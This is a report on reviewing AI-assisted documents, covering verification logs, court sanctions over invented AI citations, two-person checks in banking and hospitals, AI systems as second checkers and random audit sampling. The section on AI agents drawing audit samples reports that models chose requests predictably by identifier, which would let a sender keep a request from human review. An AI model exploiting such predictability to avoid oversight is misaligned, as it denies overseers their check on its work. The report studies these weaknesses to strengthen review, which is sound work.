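Reviewers should write each entry during the check. If they wait until the end, they have to reconstruct their comparisons from memory, and someone who skipped the check could write an equally good account. Automatic timestamps help reveal late entries. If all 20 entries in a log date from the same two minutes, the reviewer probably wrote them in one go. That is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that nobody checked, because some people take notes on paper and type them up at the end.

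The organisation also needs to hold the log centrally. In a 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ordered a party's lawyers to hand over the history of the AI-assisted research behind their citations. The lawyer who appeared in court said she could not produce it because the colleague who had done the research was by then suspended from practice. She had only the colleague's email with the citations.

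### What a software report can prove

Software can fill in much of a log automatically. A citation checker searches a legal database for each case in a draft, reports which ones it found, and may link each citation to its source. A match is good evidence that a case with that name and reference exists. If the system keeps access records, they can also show who opened a link and when, but not that the person read the case or judged whether it supports the claim.

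Some newer tools also compare the claim with the text of the source. That can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but the comparison is itself AI output and needs checking too. Even the most thorough system that Liu and colleagues tested missed some misrepresented cases. Specialist legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering also make mistakes. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues found that the tools they tested gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests used research questions, so the rates may not apply to citation checking, and the tools have changed since.

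Clearbrief's *[Law Firm] Operational Policy*, a template for law firms that use the company's citation software, shows how using a tool can replace the check. It requires a check of the first draft, another after colleagues and clients have made changes, and a last one on the day of filing. Repeating the check is sensible because each round covers a new version of the text. The template's instructions to associates also include using the software while writing to make sure that cases support the claims.

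The template asks for much thinner documentation. After the first check, the associate adds a note to the case file that they "ran the draft through Clearbrief". After the last check, a colleague uploads the draft with a note that there are no outstanding issues. The person who files the document then confirms that the notes are there. None of the notes has to record a passage checked, a discrepancy found or a correction made, so someone could comply with the documentation rules by running the software three times without reading anything. The template presents the software as a way to ensure accuracy but gives no figures on how many errors the software finds.

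It is better for the software to record the facts it can establish (the source, link, time and user) and leave the judgement to a person. The reviewer selects the passage, decides whether it supports the claim, and describes any discrepancy. If the software proposes a passage, the log should show this and whether the reviewer kept it. Otherwise the passage, the most valuable field, becomes another entry filled in by default.

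### The Reaves decision

A court asked Reaves Law Firm in Memphis for records that the firm didn't have. Reaves had sued another law firm, Baker Donelson, for malpractice after losing an employment case that cost it more than $3.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026). Baker Donelson's side identified nine problematic authorities in Reaves's filings, including cases that did not support the arguments and quotations that did not exist. Within days, Reaves filed two more documents with similar faults, including references to facts and paragraphs missing from its own complaint, as TCPAWorld's *GENERATED, FILED, SANCTIONED* (2026) reports.

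The judge, Sheryl Lipman, ordered the firm to show that each case existed and supported the argument, and that the quotations were genuine. She also asked what steps it had taken to verify the cases before citing them. A log with passages from the cases would have supplied almost all of this. *A Policy Is Not Evidence* (Kavalir, 2026) reports that Reaves instead produced an internal email from one person to two others, with a subject line about mandatory AI training. Nothing showed that the whole firm had received the email or that any training had taken place. Reaves also said that its general counsel had left, that it had reorganised the supervision of filings, and that the errors were clerical.

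On 2 June 2026 Lipman sanctioned the firm under Rule 11. She ordered it to pay the other side's related costs and to send her decision to the other judges in the district and to the state body that disciplines lawyers. LaRowe (2026) reports in *Baker Donelson Wins $45K From Tenn. Firm Over AI Misuse* that the costs came to more than $45,000.

Kavalir, a lawyer and accountant who founded an organisation called the Judgment Assurance Institute, argues that records made at the time would have put the firm in a fundamentally different position, though he accepts that they would not have made the citations real. His argument is convincing for a firm whose reviewers check carefully but overlook one altered quotation. It is harder to apply to Reaves, because a reviewer who had really filled in a passage for every citation could hardly have missed nine bad authorities. The sanctions were for false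 citations and a poor response to the court, so it isn't possible to say how much of the $45,000 was due to the missing records.

Reaves probably lost more through the two later filings. By then it had a specific complaint about its citations. With a log, it could have seen which ones nobody had compared with the source, then stopped and rechecked them.

Two decisions by Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, suggest that a firm's controls can affect how a court treats it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the source of the *Baker* citation, she removed three Butler Snow lawyers from the case but did not sanction the firm, because it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. In a 2026 case she was much more critical of the firm Burrill Watkins. In her opinion, excerpted in The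 Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026), she criticised its apparent lack of internal controls and noted that it had not explained how it enforced any policy on AI. The firms differed in other ways and neither decision depended on a verification log, but a log is an obvious way for a firm to show that it enforces its policy.

Gordon Rees, another US law firm, adopted a citation-checking policy for all briefs and repaid more than $55,000 in fees after one of its lawyers filed fake citations. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that the judge publicly reprimanded the lawyer but did not sanction the firm.

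### Do logs displace checking?

When a reviewer's time is fixed, paperwork leaves less of it for reading. It can also divert attention, since someone who has to complete seven fields for each of 20 citations may concentrate on finishing them and never ask whether the argument as a whole makes sense. The surgical studies make this worry plausible, because they show that staff can complete a form while skipping what it describes. They didn't compare teams with and without a form, so they can't show that the paperwork caused the skipping.

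The hardest fields to justify are those that have nothing to do with the check, such as a paragraph describing the reviewer's method or a risk score for each citation. They take time to fill in and don't help the reviewer find errors. Copying a passage is easier to justify because the reviewer has to locate the passage anyway to do the check. A designer can test each field in the draft form by asking whether a careful reviewer would already have the answer. If not, the field needs another good reason to be there. The location and draft number can stay because software can enter them.

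Even a well-designed log will draw some of a reviewer's attention away from what it doesn't list, including the overall judgement on a document, which is difficult to record in rows. For short, low-risk documents, a full log may well take more time than it saves, even if every field is useful.

### Do logs create legal exposure?

Lawyers sometimes advise against detailed records because an opponent may obtain them, and a log can be damaging. If a reviewer noted that a source did not support a claim and the organisation released the claim anyway, the entry proves that somebody knew about the problem.

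Courts can still ask lawyers who keep no log how they arrived at their citations, as the courts in the Reaves and Louisiana cases did. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to justify their filings. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) lists attorney-client privilege and work-product protection among the issues in the case, and Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* reports that the court rejected all four of the lawyers' objections. It fined each of them $15,000. LawNext's *sixth circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026) reports that the court emphasised that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified, however the citation was produced.

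*Whiting* involved lawyers whom the court already suspected of misconduct, so it doesn't settle whether an opponent in an ordinary lawsuit could demand a firm's logs. Companies outside the legal profession may have less protection. Organisations should take legal advice in their own jurisdiction on disclosure and on how long to keep the logs. They should apply the same retention period to every log, because deleting one after a complaint looks much worse than never having kept it.

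Entries also carry less risk when reviewers state facts that anyone can confirm, such as "Opinion concerns sentencing, does not mention discovery". An opponent could quote an opinion like "This whole section looks made up" against the organisation, and it is less useful to the person who has to fix the draft. The most dangerous entries record a discrepancy but no correction. An organisation can largely prevent them by blocking a document's release until someone has corrected each discrepancy or written down why the text can stay.

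## When a second reviewer adds protection

A verification log can show that a reviewer compared every citation with its source, but it can't reveal errors the reviewer missed. A second person might find them, which is the idea behind four-eyes review. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the second person searches for errors from scratch or just looks over the first person's result and agrees with it.

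### Fraud and honest mistakes

Banks use four-eyes review mainly against fraud. A typical maker-checker payment goes through these steps:

1. A clerk, the maker, enters the payee, account number and amount, and attaches the invoice.
2. The software holds the payment as pending and blocks the maker from approving it.
3. A second employee, the checker, opens the payment under a separate login and compares it with the invoice.
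4. The checker approves or rejects the payment. A rejected payment goes back to the maker, and any change to the details starts the approval again.
5. After approval, the bank sends the money and keeps a record of both logins and times.

A dishonest clerk can no longer send money without an accomplice, the checker's password, or a false invoice good enough to fool the checker. Even a checker who reads only some payments closely offers some protection, because the clerk can't tell which ones.

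Honest mistakes are different because the person who makes one doesn't know about it, so the second person has to search carefully to find it. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company, but also sent them almost $900 million of the bank's own money. Three people had handled the payment, one more than four-eyes review requires. The software needed settings in three fields to keep the loan principal from going out, and all three people believed one was enough.

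Some payment systems hide the maker's entry so that the checker has to do a real search. The checker types the amount and account number from the invoice, and the software compares the two entries. This catches typing errors well. It would not have helped Citibank, because people who share a wrong belief will both enter the same wrong settings.

Organisations review AI-assisted work almost entirely to catch honest mistakes, such as invented sources and wrong figures. Requiring a second signature on an AI-assisted report also prevents one person from releasing it alone, but few organisations adopt the rule for that reason.

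### Two reviewers in the running example

Under bare sign-off, the reviewers in the running example actually check half of the documents and catch 40% of the 40 monthly defects. The table shows how many defects would escape if a second person also had to approve each document, under different assumptions about the two reviewers.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 × 0.6 | 24 |
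| Two independent reviewers | 40 × 0.6 × 0.6 | about 14 |
| Two independent reviewers, each catching a quarter less because the other exists | 40 × 0.7 × 0.7 | about 20 |
| Second reviewer only confirms the first | 40 × 0.6 | 24 |
| Second reviewer only confirms, and the first catches a quarter less | 40 × 0.7 | 28 |

Two reviewers are worse than one when each relies on the other. The first checks less carefully because a colleague will look at the document later, and the colleague approves it because the first has already looked.

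The figure of 14 assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent, but in practice reviewers often miss the same errors. If both skip the same half of the documents, such as those that arrive just before a deadline, they miss about 21 errors: all 20 in the skipped documents and about one in the rest.

Two independent reviewers also take 150 hours between them, because each actually checks 100 documents. If the first reviewers checked all 200 documents properly, they would need the same 150 hours and let only 8 errors through. Before adding a second check, an organisation should therefore find out whether reviewers are actually doing the first.

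### Why pairs find less than expected

People often put less effort into a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether this happens when people monitor machines. In two experiments, participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system for failures. Some worked alone and others had a partner. Of those with a partner, some believed only the team's result would count, while others expected individual feedback at the end.

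Participants who expected only a team result made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when both partners' results were combined, these pairs did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did.

The "quarter less" in the table comes from the 25%, although the table shows pairs doing slightly better than they did in the experiments. The feedback was due only after the session, so expecting it was enough to change how people worked. Promising feedback is therefore an easy remedy, at least in a laboratory. Staff who are told for months that someone will look at their results, but never receive feedback, may well stop believing it.

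In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence from outside healthcare and found nine studies: two in aviation, three in chemical manufacturing, and four psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. None showed two people detecting errors better than one. This is discouraging, because the proofreading experiments are the closest to AI review. But nine studies, most of only fair quality, are weak evidence that second checks never work.

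A more recent study of desk work did find a benefit. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues asked 100 people to copy figures on side effects out of published clinical trials, a task much like checking the numbers in an AI-drafted report. Counted by trial, the share of extractions with errors fell after cross-checking from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for trials of other treatments.

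Cross-checking therefore removed about a third of the faulty extractions. The researchers randomly assigned which kind of trial people started with, but everyone then cross-checked, so the improvement is a before-and-after comparison. The study had no group that checked its own work twice, so some of the improvement might have come from looking at the figures again.

Whether the two reviewers check independently or together also matters. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 participants work in pairs to look for misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Participants identified these trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they checked together. They also did better on tasks that only required matching information than on tasks that required analysis.

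The experiment compared two ways of working in pairs, so it doesn't show that either beats one careful person. The difference between matching and analysis also applies to citations, where matching means confirming that a case name fits its page number and analysis means judging whether the case supports an argument. A second reviewer will probably need more time for analysis. If a rule allows the same few minutes for both, the reviewer will tend to check only that the case exists, which the first reviewer has already done.

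### Double-checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises a study of this rule in practice, led by Johanna Westbrook, an Australian health systems researcher. Observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. The hospital's policy required an independent check for nearly 70% of these doses.

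The policy clearly prohibited nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check, and it included a flow chart of each person's role. Yet of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, only 36 (1.0%) received an independent one. Another 92.5% received a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

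A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers found no significant link between mandated double-checks and fewer errors.

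This result is weak evidence against double-checking because only 231 of the doses went without a complete double-check. The data are compatible with double-checks cutting the odds of an error by about a third or raising them by about a fifth. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works, but it does show that a detailed written policy can fail to produce independent checking.

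For the other 1,577 doses a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one 416 times. Among these doses, the error rate was significantly lower with a double-check (29 per 100 doses) than without one (37 per 100). Independent checking can't explain the lower rate, because only seven of the voluntary checks were independent.

One explanation is that nurses ask for a second check when they are unsure, and a colleague pays more attention to a real question than to a routine request. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which fits this explanation. But nurses also made more voluntary checks when they weren't multitasking. A nurse who has time to call a colleague also has time to prepare the dose carefully, and might have made fewer errors even without the check. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and 12 other factors, but they couldn't adjust for how rushed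 or conscientious a nurse was. Only a study that assigns double-checks at random can separate their effect from the circumstances in which people choose them.

### Why nurses skip or share the check

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow double-checking rules. Common obstacles were interruptions, a heavy workload and having no colleague free to do the second check. In one New Zealand children's hospital, junior nurses hesitated to ask senior nurses for a check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

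Nurses also often skipped the parts that took the most thought. In a British children's hospital, they followed the rule more than 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but independently checked the dose calculation in fewer than a third of cases. An average compliance rate would not show this gap. In AI review, a second reviewer might similarly confirm every case name but rarely open a judgment.

Training alone can fail when nobody is free to do the second check. A neonatal unit in Malaysia gave its nurses lectures, posters, feedback and a new standard procedure. Afterwards, a second nurse checked the drug calculations for only 5% of doses, down from 79%. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to nurses having difficulty finding a colleague and being reluctant to interrupt those who were busy.

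Other remedies raised the reported rate of checks but not necessarily their quality. A rehabilitation unit in the United States introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign, and documented double-checks of insulin doses rose from 35% to 72%, though that figure counts only signatures. Better evidence comes from an American radiology service that made a second person's check of infusion pump settings part of the pause staff already take before a procedure. Use of the check rose from zero to 90%, and the checkers caught four programming errors before patients received the drugs. The service had also shown staff its weekly results, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

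### What happens when nurses do check independently

Researchers have tested double-checks in simulations, where they can plant errors and tell people how to check. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that double-checking caught more errors than single-checking but still missed many. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check caught one planted error, compared with two of the 22 single-check pairs. In some pairs, one nurse raised a concern and the other wrongly reassured or hurried them.

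Westbrook's team later ran a trial that enforced independence, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each simulation, two nurses gave medicines with planted errors under both conditions, in random order. The table shows the share of errors they found. The last column, calculated from the single-check rate, shows the share two people would find if their misses were unrelated.

| Nurses | One nurse | Two nurses, independent | Two nurses, if misses were unrelated |
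|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Experienced nurses came close to the theoretical benefit. Less experienced nurses gained nothing, and their drop from 73% to 67% could be chance. They seem to have relied on the second check, because they found clearly fewer errors when they checked first in a pair than when they checked alone. So knowing that someone else will check can be enough to cause social loafing, even when neither person sees the other's result.

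Westbrook uses the trial to argue for ending mandatory double-checks, and emphasises the loss of individual effort. She also reports that nurses thought independent checks unworkable on a busy ward. Both points are fair, but pairs did find more errors overall. The practical objection is weaker for an organisation that reviews documents, because a document can wait an hour for a second reader more easily than a patient in pain can wait for medicine, and the two reviewers don't need to be in the same room.

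Westbrook also cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not rise over 40 months and 4,417 patients. This suggests that the old checks did little. It doesn't show that independent checks would do little, and other changes in care during those years could have hidden a small effect.

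Better evidence from real wards may come from a British trial. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) is funding a five-year programme, begun in January 2025, to develop a safe single check and test it by introducing it to different groups at different times. The programme aims to find out whether fewer double-checks reduce costs without increasing harm to patients (NIHR, 2025).

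### How to set up the second review

The second reviewer should record their own findings before seeing the first reviewer's. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second nurse work directly from the doctor's original order, and that software let each nurse enter a calculation separately and flag any difference. For a document, the second reviewer would get the draft and the sources, but not the first reviewer's log.

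This conflicts with the design of the log. Copied passages make an entry quick to confirm, but for the same reason they steer the next reader. A reviewer who sees a passage someone else chose is likely to check whether it matches the claim, and may miss that the court takes it back in the judgment's next paragraph. The second reviewer should therefore not open the log until they have finished. The two reviewers can then compare results and return to the source wherever they disagree.

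Both reviewers need the same version of the draft. If the second one gets a copy that the first has already corrected, nobody can tell what the second would have found alone. After the comparison, someone has to merge the corrections and check the changed passages again.

The rule also has to specify whether the reviewers check the same material. When time is short, dividing the work is much better. Suppose that two reviewers each have time to check half of the citations in the running example and find 80% of the defects in what they check. If they divide the citations between them, every citation gets one check and 8 defects are missed. If both check the same half, about 21 are missed.

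Having a second reviewer repeat checks is worthwhile once every item has had one real check. Two full independent checks would let fewer than two of the 40 errors through, if the misses were unrelated. Few documents justify that much effort. An organisation can divide most of the citations between the two reviewers and have both of them check only those on which the conclusion depends.

Reviewers can also divide the work by type of error. One checks the citations, while the other starts from the question the document answers and lists what a complete answer should contain. The two are then less likely to both miss an omission, because the second reviewer doesn't start from the draft.

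However the reviewers divide the work, the record should show who found which error, not just "reviewed by A and B". Reviewers need this record to get individual feedback, which restored the advantage of pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. When both have checked the same items, the overlap between the errors they found also helps to estimate how many they both missed.

The second reviewer must be able to refuse approval. Someone who reports to the author, or who knows that a refusal will make the team miss its deadline, may give way on a doubtful citation. A peer from another team who knows the subject is often a better choice than a subordinate. The rule should say that a document can't be released while either reviewer objects, and name a person who decides if they can't agree.

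A second review can miss many errors, as Sullivan & Cromwell's did. If a rule only requires "review by a second lawyer", that person could read just for style. The rule should state which errors the second reviewer has to look for and what they must open to check for them.

### Senior approval of AI-written code

Software teams often require another engineer to approve a change before it goes live. In March 2026, after a run of outages, news outlets reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed parts of that coverage, including how much AI contributed to the outages. The reported rule would address some weaknesses of four-eyes review but leave others in place.

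A senior engineer usually has the knowledge to recognise a bad change and the authority to refuse it. But the approval is likely to be a primed check, because the request already contains the author's description of the change and a list of passed tests. If an AI system wrote the code, the tests and the description, all three may rest on the same misunderstanding and so agree with one another. The check is more independent if the senior engineer starts from the requirement, notes what could go wrong, such as an empty file or two customers paying at the same moment, and tests those cases before reading the author's explanation.

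Time is the other problem, since AI makes code faster to write but not to read. A senior engineer with eight junior colleagues who each submit five changes a day would have 40 changes to approve, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at ten minutes each. An engineer under that pressure is likely to start signing off changes without properly reviewing them, as happened with the mortgage affidavits.

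A rule that requires senior approval only for AI-assisted changes also fails when engineers don't declare their use of AI, so it is safer to base the requirement on what a change could damage. Changes to code that moves money, controls access or deletes data would always need senior approval, while a change to a button's colour would not.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

European law has one explicit rule requiring two people to check an AI system's output. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

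Suppose a venue's system flags a visitor as someone on a list of banned people. If the law allows the venue to use such a system at all, two trained people would have to compare the images before staff turned the visitor away. The rule is meant to address the familiar danger that a match on the screen primes the first person to agree with it, and that person's agreement then primes the second.

The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article doesn't require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second. The Act's preamble says that one of the two may be the person operating the system, and that it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the result, but not that each made their own comparison. To show that, the organisation would have to hide the first answer and record what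 each person saw.

The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule also doesn't apply to other high-risk AI, such as systems that rank job applicants, although the rest of Article 14 requires human oversight for those too. AI-drafted briefs and reports aren't covered either.

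The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Organisations can use the extra time to test whether their second confirmations are independent.

### AI as the second checker

An AI system can check a document in minutes, and it doesn't check less carefully because a colleague will check the document too. It can also work without seeing the human reviewer's results. The main doubts are whether it finds the errors that people miss and whether it makes correct text worse.

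*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that a model's test score is a poor guide to its value as a reviewer. Two small language models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed another model's answers, 786 of which were correct.

| Reviewing model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
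| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

Haiku corrected more errors than GPT-5.4-mini but made the answers worse overall. Larger models may do better, and multiple-choice questions are very different from legal briefs. The result still supports having the AI flag problems without changing the text. A person can then check the source and dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

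Agreement between AI systems is also weak evidence of accuracy. In another test, Bui and Mai used 48 reports on forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. Two procedures for producing the final answer differed on only five reports. The researchers recomputed all the answers from the data and found that each procedure was right on only eight. At least 35 of the 43 answers the procedures agreed on were therefore wrong. Anyone who investigated only the disagreements would have missed nearly all the errors.

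Shared blind spots are a particular risk when the same model writes and checks a draft. Using a model from a different developer may help, but different models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data. For citations, it is safer to have the checker retrieve the source and quote the relevant passage, so that its answer depends less on its training.

Omissions are harder for AI checkers to catch than false statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this in medicine in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. AI systems there draft notes from recorded consultations, and a second model often checks them. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, one note contained an added or altered fact. They then measured how often the checking model scored the flawed note below the correct one, which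 would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

Across eight checker designs, the success rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote across several runs didn't make the checkers useful for detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that the open question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine.

The checker did better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A more cautious version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Both versions still missed most of the omissions. The lead author works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, but the team has released the test material, so others can repeat the work.

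Human reviewers may be a useful complement here. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The AI can then check names and the wording of quotations, while a person lists what the document should contain and judges whether the sources support its main claims.

The order of work matters as much between a person and an AI as it does between two people. If the AI report comes first, it primes the human reviewer, who may look only at the flagged passages. It is better for the reviewer to finish their own part before opening the report. They should also open the sources for a few citations that the AI passed, because the electricity reports show how many errors unflagged passages can contain.

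## How many documents to audit, and what a clean sample shows

Reviewers, second readers and AI checkers all miss errors, and a spot audit can estimate how many. A spot audit can be an outcome audit, which looks for errors still in the document, or a process audit, which looks for evidence that the reviewer did the required check.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor first needs a complete list of the work. Staff don't always declare their use of AI, so it is safer to export every released document from the filing system. In the running example, that gives 200 entries a month.

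The auditor also has to choose whether to sample whole documents or single citations. With whole documents, the auditor opens each one once and can check for omissions too. Sampling single citations from many documents gives a more reliable error rate for the same number of citations, because the errors in one document often have a common cause.

After the documents are released, someone other than the reviewers should draw the sample with a random number generator. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) lists three sampling methods for factories: pick each item independently with the same probability, take every *n*th item, or pick one at random from each block of *n*. Taking every twentieth item works for machine parts, but reviewers could predict which documents would be audited. Picking one from each block of 20 is less predictable, but if none of the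 first 19 documents has been picked, reviewers know the last one will be.

Picking documents by eye, which auditors call haphazard sampling, is no substitute for random selection. Some experts recommend larger samples to offset its bias. Hall, Herron and colleagues tested that advice in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population* by having 142 participants pick haphazard samples from two populations. Hall and Herron wrote about the results for accountants, urging the profession to rethink its heavy reliance on haphazard sampling and to use random selection for critical work.

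Like a second reviewer, the auditor should work from the document and its sources without seeing the reviewer's log. After recording their findings, the auditor can open the log to see whether the reviewer checked a faulty citation and missed the error, or never checked it.

### Why an AI agent shouldn't make the draw

An organisation that uses AI agents to process documents may also want the agents to choose which ones to audit. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested four models on this task. They showed each model one invented customer request at a time and told it to send about 1% of requests to a human, at random and regardless of content. Most requests carried an identifier, such as a long string of letters and digits that can be read as a number.

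In one test with 1,008 requests, the right number of selections was about ten. Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none, Claude Sonnet 5 two and GPT-6 Luna four. GPT-6 Sol selected nine, which was close to the right number, but its choices were predictable. In a repeat with 1,008 new requests, it selected 17, all from the 18 with identifiers in the lowest 1% of possible values. A sender who knew this pattern and could choose a request's identifier could keep that request from human review.

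Telling the models not to use any field of the request didn't solve the problem, because they then selected nothing for review. They did much better when each request came with a random number drawn elsewhere, which they followed in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. But only six of those numbers meant the request should be reviewed, which is too few to show that the method is reliable for rare selections.

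The requests were synthetic, each experiment ran once, and the models had no tools. An agent that can run code might do better by calling a random number generator. But a few lines of code can draw the sample without the agent, and anyone can inspect that code.

### Random and targeted samples

In a random sample, every document has the same chance of selection, so on average the sample's error rate matches the rate in the whole month's work. A targeted sample, which concentrates on documents that seem risky, usually contains more errors, but its error rate describes only the documents chosen.

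In the running example, bare sign-off misses 24 errors among 4,000 citations, a rate of 0.6%. Ten randomly drawn documents contain 1.2 of these errors on average. If the auditor instead picks all ten from a risky quarter of the documents that holds half of the errors, they contain 2.4 on average, twice as many for the same work. The error rate in this sample is 1.2%, double the true rate, but the auditor can't tell how far off it is without a random sample.

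According to *Basics of Inspections*, the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, picks most of the audits it inspects because it sees a heightened risk of material misstatement, and draws the rest at random. Its *2026 inspections procedures* state that the inspected firm cannot limit or influence the choice. For firms it inspects every three years, the PCAOB cautions in *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data* that the selected audits are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable over time.

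The same problem makes it hard to interpret the regulator's latest reports on the largest firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) calls the firms' improvement between the 2024 and 2025 inspection cycles "remarkable". The firms may have done better audits, or the inspectors may have chosen easier ones or judged them less strictly. If the regulator reported results for randomly selected audits separately, readers could at least rule out the choice of easier audits as an explanation for any improvement in those results.

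A review rule may need both a random sample and a targeted one. The random sample gives an error rate the organisation can track from month to month, and it includes documents that nobody considered risky. The targeted sample finds more errors to correct. The results have to be kept separate, because adding errors from the targeted sample to the random one inflates the estimated error rate.

The auditor can also favour risky documents and still estimate the month's errors, as long as the draw within each group is random. For example, the auditor could draw five of the 50 risky documents and five of the other 150. Each risky document in the sample then represents ten, and each of the others represents 30. Multiplying the errors found in each group by its weight and adding the results gives an estimate for the whole month.

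### How large the sample has to be

Suppose a share *p* of all citations is defective. The chance that one randomly drawn citation is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, the chance of an entirely clean sample has to be 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

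*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one defective citation, an auditor has to check 29 randomly chosen citations if 10% are defective, 59 if 5% are, and 299 if 1% are. The size of the organisation hardly matters unless the sample is a large share of its work.

The same formula, solved for *p*, gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of *n* documents. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p* and *p* is roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. If none of *n* patients has a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30.

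In the running example, auditing 5% of the documents means checking 200 citations across ten documents, which takes seven and a half hours a month. If all 200 are clean, the organisation can claim only that fewer than about 1.5% of its citations are defective. Unreviewed drafts have an assumed error rate of 1%, so a clean audit cannot rule out that nobody is reviewing the drafts.

At the 1% defect rate, a random sample of 200 citations is clean about 13% of the time. If reviewers properly check every document, 0.2% of citations are still defective, and the sample is clean 67% of the time. A clean month is therefore five times as likely when reviewers do their job, which makes it some evidence of good reviewing, but not strong evidence. Three clean months in a row give 600 citations and an upper limit of about 0.5% on the defect rate, provided that the people, tools and type of work haven't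 changed.

A sample with errors also gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. Two defective citations in 200 suggest a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If the next month's sample contains four, that alone doesn't show that reviewing has got worse.

These calculations assume that the auditor finds every error. An auditor who finds only 80% of them would see a clean sample about 20% of the time at the 1% rate, and the limit after a clean month would rise from 1.5% to about 1.9%. An organisation can estimate the share an auditor finds by planting known errors, called seeded errors, in the work and counting how many the auditor catches.

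### When errors cluster in one document

The formula also assumes that one defective citation doesn't make another more likely. In practice, an author who pastes in a chatbot's list of cases without reading it can produce a document full of invented sources, while other documents are clean.

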